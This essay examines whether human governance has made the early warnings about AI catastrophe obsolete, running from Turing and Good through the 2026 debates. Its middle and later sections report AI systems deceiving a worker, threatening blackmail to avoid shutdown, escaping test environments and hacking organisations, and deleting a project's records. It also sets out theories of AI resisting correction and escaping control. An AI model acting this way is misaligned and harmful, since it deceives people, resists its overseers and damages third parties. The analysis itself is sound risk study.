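# Has human governance made the early warnings about AI catastrophe obsolete?

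## What the early warnings said, and what would make them out of date

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Almost since the field began, some of the people closest to it have warned that humans might build machines more capable than themselves and then be unable to control them. The English mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility in 1951. The best-known book on the subject, *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out in 2014. The early warnings are the arguments published from 1951 to 2014, before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, existed.

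People now disagree about whether the warnings still matter. Some point to the laws, company rules, tests and technical safeguards developed for AI, and conclude that humans can govern it and need not fear losing control of it. Others answer that nobody has shown that humans can govern systems much stronger than today's, which may arrive before the means of controlling them.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower meaning, extinction alone, since most of the present debate is about that, though it notes that philosophers also use the term for permanent collapse and inescapable dystopias. The wider meaning suits the early texts better, because several early writers worried about machines taking charge and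 said little about whether people would survive it.

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, restrain or stop an AI system. It need not threaten humanity's survival; a program that its operators could not control for one night in one data centre would count. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Governance capacity is the proven ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, test, restrain and, if necessary, stop AI systems, including when alignment fails.

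AI could also help cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what it is told, for instance by helping someone design a biological weapon. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse of this sort separately from disasters caused by AI with goals of its own. The early warnings are mostly about AI with goals of its own, and they rest on four premises that a reader can accept or reject individually.

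### Machines will surpass people

*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reviews the transcripts of talks that five British computer pioneers gave in May and June 1951. Three of them discussed a remark by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree accepted the remark, Max Newman had doubts about it, and Turing rejected what people usually take it to imply. Turing said that the machine does follow its orders, but the people giving them need not know what will result.

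Turing also wondered what would happen if a machine came to think better than we do, and suggested that people might keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He went further in a second talk that year, whose conclusion Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Turing said little about how this would happen, and scholars still argue about how far he was joking.

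Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could overtake people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good also replied to people who saw no point in building a machine merely as clever as a man. He thought that if engineers could do that, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

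Good saw promise in the machine as well as danger. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. He took an existing estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, 100,000 million pounds, and valued the machine at a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and that it was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

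### Their goals may differ from ours

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that a machine's goals can cause trouble even if the machine is not cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time.

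His evidence was a program that played checkers. Its programmer had given it a set of factors to consider, such as the value and mobility of the pieces. Between games, the program reviewed the record, worked out which weighting of those factors correlated with winning, and used the new weights in later games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who could not foresee its tactics because he had chosen the factors but not the weights.

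That is harmless in checkers, but Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He concluded that when a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Decades later, this became known as the alignment problem.

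Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. It does not imply that intelligent machines will have bad goals, only that nobody can count on intelligence alone to give them good ones. A machine might understand human values in every detail and have no motive to act on them.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute whom Swoboda and colleagues quote from a 2024 newspaper interview, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. The disagreement is about whether understanding a value brings any tendency to follow it. If so, the second premise is much weaker for the most capable machines, though a less capable one would still bankrupt Wiener's bottle factory.

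### Almost any goal gives a reason to gain resources and resist correction

A different goal is not necessarily dangerous, but the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that even a seemingly harmless one could be. Without special precautions, he wrote, a chess-playing robot would resist being shut down, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

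The argument doesn't assume that the robot feels hatred or fear. Suppose it picks whatever action it predicts will win the most chess games. A robot that is off wins no games, so staying on scores better than going off. More computing power would improve its chess, so acquiring more scores well. If someone rewrote its goal, it would win fewer games in future, so protecting the goal scores well too. The same conclusions follow if the goal is making paperclips or researching cancer.

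Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the general claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own intelligence and keeping one's goals intact as intermediate goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, described a consequence in his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. A powerful system could destroy people without any ill will, because it had another use for the matter they are made of.

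By 1970 Good had decided that Turing's power switch was less simple than it sounded. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the machine recommends its own operators, sees that they are well paid, and picks older men who do not fear for their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, locked up. The scene is half satire, but a trusted adviser could accomplish every step except the last by giving advice. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they do with politicians.

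This premise has two limits. Omohundro's robot behaves badly "without special precautions", so the argument describes a default, which good design might change. The argument is also about systems that choose actions for their long-run results, so it applies much less to a program that answers one question and stops than to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human intervention.

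### The change may be too fast to correct

People correct most of their technological mistakes after making them, but the last premise is that with AI there may be no time to do so. Wiener compared this to a driver who may hit a wall before realizing it is there. He wrote that to ward off disaster, our understanding of our machines should develop in step with what they can do.

He added a comparison with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles may be unable to stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Likewise, people might have a working off switch but lack the information to know, until too late, that they ought to use it.

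Wiener was thinking of machines that run faster than people, and Good's intelligence explosion adds the idea that machines could improve faster than people can follow. This is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI does the research that produces stronger AI, which then does that research better. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, weeks or months.

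Yudkowsky used the comparison of a nuclear chain reaction to explain how slow progress could suddenly become fast. In this comparison, each improvement a system makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is less than 1, the chain dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, or about 1,667 when *k* is 0.9994. When *k* is 1.0006, the chain can continue indefinitely, with the size of each round doubling about every 1,156 rounds. An observer would hardly notice *k* rising from 0.9994 to 1.0006. This arithmetic leaves out how long a round takes, which is the source of much of the disagreement. People would have plenty of time to react if every round needed a year of experiments and a new computer chip factory, but less than a day per doubling if a round took a minute.

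The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge described the same worry in a 1993 essay, which Muehlhauser also quotes. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Given enough years, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

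Bostrom's book combined these ideas. Brundage (2015) reviewed it and found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the full argument as follows. People fail to specify what they want, and the machine acquires the usual intermediate goals and improves itself past human level. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the machine, it resists, and by then it is capable enough to win.

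An existential catastrophe by this route requires all four premises, or something close to them, but loss of control on a smaller scale requires fewer. Wiener's argument needed only a badly chosen purpose and a fast machine, so he could have been right about loss of control even if Good was wrong about an intelligence explosion. Refuting one of these warnings therefore does not necessarily refute the others.

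### The argument that governance has made the warnings obsolete

None of these authors except perhaps Vinge said that disaster was certain. Good wrote "provided that", Omohundro wrote "without special precautions", and Wiener told his readers what they had better make sure of. They were describing what happens if people fail to take certain steps. That leaves an opening for someone to say that people have now taken them, and the obsolescence argument goes through it:

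1. The early warnings were about AI systems that humans could not govern.
2. Humans can now govern AI.
3. Humans will still be able to govern AI when it is much stronger.
4. So the early warnings no longer give reason for concern.

Swoboda and colleagues discuss a closely related argument, that people will have chances to step in before a catastrophe. They call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

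The first step is a fair reading of the texts, except that Wiener worried about some machines that already existed. The claim that humans can now govern AI is about the present, so it can be tested directly against evidence. That evidence includes whether tests find dangerous abilities, whether companies obey the law, and whether anybody can stop a system that misbehaves. People disagree about what the evidence shows, but they know roughly which evidence is relevant.

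Even if every AI system in use today were thoroughly understood and easy to stop, it would follow only that today's systems are no threat. Good could have agreed with that and still kept his warning as written, because he was writing about a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything. To show that the warnings are obsolete, the argument also needs a claim about systems that do not exist yet, and only step 3 can provide it.

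Step 3 also doesn't follow from step 2 by ordinary extrapolation. With bridges or aircraft, a good record is decent evidence about the next model, but Good, Vinge and Bostrom gave specific reasons to expect AI to be different. Good's machine gets round the switch because, unlike a weaker machine, it is cleverer than its operators. Vinge's prisoner escapes because he thinks faster than his jailers. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak because that serves its goals, and stops once it is strong enough not to need to. If that can happen, a long run of good behaviour looks the same whether the system is safe or is waiting until it is stronger.

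These reasons for doubt do not prove that step 3 is false. It could be true because AI's abilities level off before they outrun human oversight, or because methods of control improve at least as fast as the systems do, which meets Wiener's condition that understanding keep step with performance. Or institutions might be strong enough to stop developers from building systems that nobody can control. The obsolescence argument depends on at least one of these being true, and each requires different evidence.

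### Three meanings of "unfounded"

People who call the early warnings unfounded do not all mean the same thing.

Some people who call the warnings obsolete mean that they never had a good basis. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. They also report that some critics consider even the assumption that AI could escape human control scientifically unfounded. Part of the complaint is that many papers tie loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. That is a fair criticism of those papers, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot doesn't need to be either. Bareis and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the warnings, since they think such futures can only be judged more or less plausible, not proven or disproven.

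Others mean that events have refuted the warnings. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and that date passed without one. Turing allowed a thousand years, so his deadline is still far off. But a missed date is stronger evidence against a forecaster's timing than against the mechanism he described, so anyone who argues this way has to say which premise the events contradict.

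The third claim, which is the obsolescence argument proper, is that the warnings were sound when they were written but governance has since made them out of date. Of the three claims, it gives Turing and Wiener the most credit. It is also in one respect the hardest to defend, because anyone who makes it accepts that the danger was real and so has to show what removed it.

These positions do not combine into a stronger case. If machines could never have escaped human control, the fact that they have not done so is no evidence that the safety tests worked. A critic who says both that the danger was always imaginary and that regulation has dealt with it undercuts each claim with the other.

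Governance has made some warnings out of date. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. They were right, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments phased out most of those gases. Hardly anyone worries about the ozone layer now, but the gases can still damage it, so the worry would return if countries stopped following the treaty.

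## How the debate changed between 2014 and 2026

When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, the people arguing about whether humans could lose control of AI were mostly philosophers and a few computer scientists. By the end of 2026, the heads of AI companies, the presidents of the United States and China, and the Secretary-General of the United Nations had joined the debate. The premises were still roughly those of Good and Wiener, but different people took them seriously and wanted governments to act on them.

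### Letters and a summit, 2014 to 2023

In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking brought the subject to a wide public in a warning he wrote with Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact "on whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025).

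In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tegmark, organised two open letters. The first, in January, called for more research into making AI reliable and beneficial, and the second, in July, called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. Neither letter called for companies to stop building more capable systems.

Even so, some researchers thought the subject premature. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in machine learning, reportedly compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This is an objection about timing, since Mars could become overcrowded if enough people went there. A more detailed version of the objection appeared ten years later.

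In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published a third letter, calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signers asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The laboratories did not pause. In May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

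The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the sentence but had not signed the pause letter. Those choices are consistent, because a person can believe in the danger and doubt that a six-month pause would help. But the sentence was also much easier to sign, since it committed nobody to anything. It remained unclear for another three years whether these people would accept a limit on their own work.

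The British government held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres stressed the need for a "sustained and structured conversation" (UN News, *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*, 2023), which was about as much as anyone in his position was asking for at the time.

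### Paris, and the case for worrying later

By February 2025, when France hosted the summit, the organisers had renamed it the AI Action Summit. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. By contrast, in a speech that UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility* (2025) reproduces, Guterres said that the world was not ready for what was coming and might not even be ready for the present.

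The Brookings commentary, published that July, welcomed the turn away from existential risk. It argued that bigger training runs were bringing smaller improvements, and cited a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. It concluded that there was plenty of time, and that policymakers should spend most of it on more urgent harms.

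The commentary disputed only the early warnings' claim that superintelligent systems were near. It accepted that nobody had solved the alignment problem, and that building such systems before someone did would be extremely risky. The whole case for waiting therefore rested on a forecast about AI research, which was out of date within about a year.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make AI improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. But every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked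 the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

The first half of this is Good's intelligence explosion. In a personal comment, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had in 2008. The signers were more surprising than the argument, because they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. In 2023 the call for a pause had come largely from outside the leading laboratories.

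The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) that its signers wanted to be able to slow down later, and were not asking anyone to slow down now. The wording also avoided spelling out the existential threat, so that people with different views of it could sign. The signatures therefore show that more than a thousand employees wanted a way to slow down, but they are much weaker evidence of how many expected a catastrophe.

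The companies' replies were just as careful. OpenAI said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (Reuters, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went a little further that day, suggesting in a podcast interview that development may have to slow so that society has time to "harden" against the new abilities (Hadas Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, 2026).

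### A resignation and a number

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his argument. Without calling the companies' safety work fake, Coxon said it was inadequate to the pressure it is under, because researchers who see the danger carry on in the belief that a competitor would otherwise get there first. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. In his thread, he listed "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" among the costly measures that might be necessary (Nairametrics, *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

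The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* (2026) reports that he is worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. He considers the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

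Hubinger's number drew most of the attention, which was more than it deserved. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) objected that listeners take a figure from someone with Hubinger's job title for an expert estimate. The objection is right, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. It applies equally to very low estimates and to neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% within three decades, which Wong (2026) cites in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*

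Gold's objection doesn't apply to Hubinger's other statement, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. That statement is about the present, and Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether it is true. It is a bigger problem for the obsolescence argument than his first claim, because step 3 of the argument is about superintelligent systems.

Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him, but the American government did not. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the president, quotes Donald Trump's answer to a reporter the next day: "Whoever wins AI wins." Vance described companies that plead for regulation as a Trojan horse. The industry was also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*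 (2026) lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed, although Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July letter.

### China

The Chinese government had its own version of the argument well before that summer. In July 2023 its ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Both quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The memo gathers statements that suggest China would cooperate, so it is a good guide to what Chinese officials have said but weak evidence of their priorities.

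Loss of control entered Chinese policy documents in September 2024. According to Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an official safety framework said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. Such a system might compete with humans for control. Apart from the self-awareness, this is very close to what Omohundro expected of his chess robot. A second version of the framework, a year later, added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence.

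*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the second version, whose drafters wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. None of this is binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards faster than the United States would. China's binding AI rules have mainly served to control political content. Sheehan and Singer also observe that, for the Communist Party, losing human control of an AI means losing party control of it. Overall, they judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice.

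Official statements have since become stronger. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response should ensure that AI is "always under human control". Practice is harder to interpret. Jacques Thibodeau reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", the development that most worried the American employees.

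Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that many shared warnings have led to little cooperation because defining the risk has itself become a matter of international rivalry. A nuclear weapon's blast can be measured, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction what the greatest danger from AI is, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look indispensable, Europe's talk of ethics favours its experience as a regulator, and China's talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong concludes that a single worldwide agreement is neither achievable nor necessary, but not that the dangers are imaginary.

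The theory that talk of existential risk serves the speaker's interests has some merit. China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure, a warning that suits China because it places the danger in a rival's products. Vance's remark about a Trojan horse expresses a similar suspicion about companies. But the theory fits governments less well than it did. By the time Dong was writing, the American government had largely stopped talking about existential risk, even though such talk was supposed to serve American interests. A year later, a leading Chinese party journal took up the subject.

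In the November issue of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Thibodeau cites Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Thibodeau adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst".

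The passage is a small part of a long essay. Qing Yuan also discusses faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries, and condemns export controls and "small circles" of states that bypass the UN. Qing Yuan does not call for slowing AI development, and advises building trust through the least sensitive subjects first, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That may be realistic diplomacy, but it leaves the gravest danger the essay lists until last, and Qing Yuan also complains that negotiations on AI rules often take years while the technology changes quickly.

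After a summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. On 20 November, the day after they met again in Shenzhen, he said that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails". China's short record of the second meeting adds little detail, so nobody outside the two governments can yet tell what the guardrails would be.

### The UN asks for a framework

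Guterres made his own proposal three days later, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to do this themselves (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

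Since Bletchley, Guterres had moved from asking for a conversation to setting a deadline, partly because of a June report by the UN's new scientific panel on AI. According to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), the panel's members warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users" and that it was outpacing governments' ability to adapt. In Bridgetown, Guterres said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", almost the same condition Wiener had set in 1960.

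The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He used these examples to describe what governments still have to do for AI, though someone who thinks the early warnings are obsolete might use them too. He was arguing for a bigger role for his own organisation, and a Secretary-General can ask for a framework but cannot impose one. He also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold countries to the deadline.

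### From thought experiments to incidents

Apart from Wiener's checkers program, the early writers mostly had to imagine their machines, so critics could always reply that no such machine existed. By 2025 researchers had real examples. The Brookings commentary describes a program that learned to collect points in a racing game by circling instead of finishing the race. It also describes GPT-4 pretending to be a person with a vision impairment to get a worker's help with a test meant to keep machines out, and an Anthropic model that threatened, in an experiment, to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down. It argues that such systems were too limited to do much damage.

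In the summer of 2026, AI models did some real damage. Besides the OpenAI case, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, got past the barriers of a British government test environment. In 2008 a chess robot that breaks into other machines was a thought experiment, but critics can no longer say that nothing like it happens. The resemblance is imperfect, since the OpenAI and Anthropic models were taking part in hacking tests and people had given them something to attack.

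The debate has also shifted to a different obstacle to turning AI off. Turing suggested cutting the power, and Good worried that a clever machine would talk its operators out of it. The employees who signed the July letter, and Coxon too, said that the people who could turn off an AI are afraid a rival won't turn off theirs. This problem can arise without a clever machine, and even a perfectly obedient AI would leave it unsolved. No test of a model's behaviour can show that anyone has solved it.

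Small countries also have no way to shut off a company's AI models. An interviewer in Bridgetown asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to them in an emergency. She said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would protect Barbados from a model it had bought, but it would not stop the same model from running in other countries or its developer from training a stronger one.

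## The case that human institutions can keep AI under control

Mottley wants a kill switch for emergencies, but societies usually control technology through lawsuits, licences, audits and customers who won't buy products that don't work. Some scholars think that these controls, with improvements, will be enough for AI too. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, does not believe that the machine described in the early warnings can exist. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but think that people can still decide how much power it has, as they write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

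### Mueller's three fallacies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025, Mueller calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". He blames the illusion on three fallacies.

One is unlimited generality. People see a machine that can do many things and conclude that a later version will do everything. Good's warning depends on that conclusion, because there will never be an ultraintelligent machine if machines' abilities always have limits. Other warnings don't require unlimited generality. An AI that was excellent at breaking into computers but very bad at most other things could still copy itself to places where nobody could delete it, which is much of what Omohundro feared from his chess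 robot.

Mueller next disputes the belief that a clever machine will have human-like motives, such as a wish to survive or to dominate. Evolution gave people those wishes, and machines have a different history. This argument answers most films about AI well, along with the Chinese safety framework's picture of an AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power, but it is a weak reply to Omohundro, whose robot would avoid being switched off even without such a wish.

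Nearly a year later, Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) made a similar argument about that summer's break-ins by AI agents. It said there was little evidence that the agents had acted of their own volition, but added that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". If so, Mueller could be right about the machines' motives without having shown that they are safe.

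The last fallacy, unlimited physical power, is the assumption that a machine that can outthink people can do anything to them. Mueller's objection to it is the best of the three, because an AI depends on people to make its chips, guard its buildings and supply its electricity. But Good's satirical machine of 1970 achieved its aims through people who took its advice. So the objection holds only as long as people, and the equipment they connect to computer networks, don't give a machine the physical power it lacks.

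### Ordinary errors and ordinary remedies

Mueller thinks the only concern left is that machines do not always do what their makers intended. He considers such gaps ordinary and thinks that feedback, law and contract correct them. Wiener's bottle factory illustrates this. The owner sees the unsold bottles piling up and changes the program. If he doesn't, his suppliers sue, his bank calls in its loan and the machines stop, even if none of these creditors understands the program.

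However, feedback, lawsuits and contracts mostly work after something has gone wrong, so somebody has to notice the harm, survive it and find someone to hold responsible. That is realistic for Wiener's bottle factory but not for his other machine, which learned about war from games and would get its first real feedback from a nuclear war.

Mueller calls the danger of an all-powerful machine imaginary and leaves ordinary error to the law. Because these are different dangers, the two claims are consistent, but neither can substitute for the other. If he is wrong about the fallacies, a good record of correcting ordinary errors does not show that anyone could correct a machine much more capable than its makers.

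Because he thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, he sees no point in a regulator for it and wants governments to regulate each use of AI separately. Medical device regulators would oversee a program that reads X-rays, and road regulators would oversee one that drives lorries. These regulators already know what harm looks like in their fields, and they can start without waiting for anyone to define AGI. The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that misbehaves before anyone has put it to a particular use.

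### Misbehaviour in products that people use

Mueller also wrote that such misbehaviour had not appeared in deployed products, a claim that later events can test.

Mueller's statement was already untrue if misbehaviour means any gap between what a system's makers intended and what it did. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a failure that looks obvious in hindsight, since the developers evidently had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Three months before Mueller's article appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the harmful effects of chatbots' sycophancy, their habit of flattering and agreeing with users, had surprised most observers. These cases contradict Mueller's statement but not his theory, which predicts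 that products will have faults and that their makers will fix them.

A more recent case closely fits the theory. The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* (2026) describes what happened when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was clearing a software cache for a project in Bengaluru that makes digital records of old inscriptions. A quoting error turned a routine command into one that deleted files. For four minutes the agent did not recognise that its own command was doing the damage, and when it tried to stop the process, its safety system blocked the attempt twice. The project lost about 15% of its records, including photographs of temples and hero stones. The agent was not scheming, and the owners have learned from the accident. They are now spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups, though these come too late to save the lost records.

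On a stricter reading, Mueller's statement covers only AI that deceives people or breaks out of the limits they set. The events of 2026 test this narrower claim. According to Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* (2026), Meta reported after the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins that one of its agents had also gained unauthorised access to servers. According to Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026), Google announced in September that Gemini models had unknowingly hacked three companies in May.

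Mueller has a fair answer to at least some of this. Tondapu points out in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?* (2026) that the OpenAI and Anthropic models were in tests with weakened safeguards, not in ordinary consumer deployments.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the incidents at Level 2 of the institute's five warning levels for loss of control, which start at 0. That rating does not prove that the problem has reached real products either. Level 1 is for signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations, but the institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which defines the levels, allows a Level 2 rating for several research findings that point to the same danger, as well as for isolated incidents in production.

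So the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents do not refute the strict version of Mueller's statement, but they make it much less comforting. The organisations whose systems the models entered were not part of any test, and it must have made little difference to them that the models were not yet on sale. Regulators responsible for particular uses of AI would have had little basis for acting, because nobody was using these models for medicine, transport or banking. Mueller could still point out that the law against breaking into computers applies in every industry, but that law does not require a developer to build a secure test environment beforehand.

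### Inventing a technology and using it

Narayanan and Kapoor are as confident as Mueller that people can stay in charge, but their argument relies on much weaker claims about the limits of machines. They call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they include electricity and the internet, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. They use it to describe AI today, predict the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat AI. They write that AI is a tool that we "can and should remain in control of", and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

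Their reasoning starts with the difference between inventing, applying and adopting a technology. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, as they use the term, turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, often with changes to laws and to how people organise their work. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a breakthrough in the laboratory does not remove the limits on the other stages.

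Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant training and managing their workers differently.

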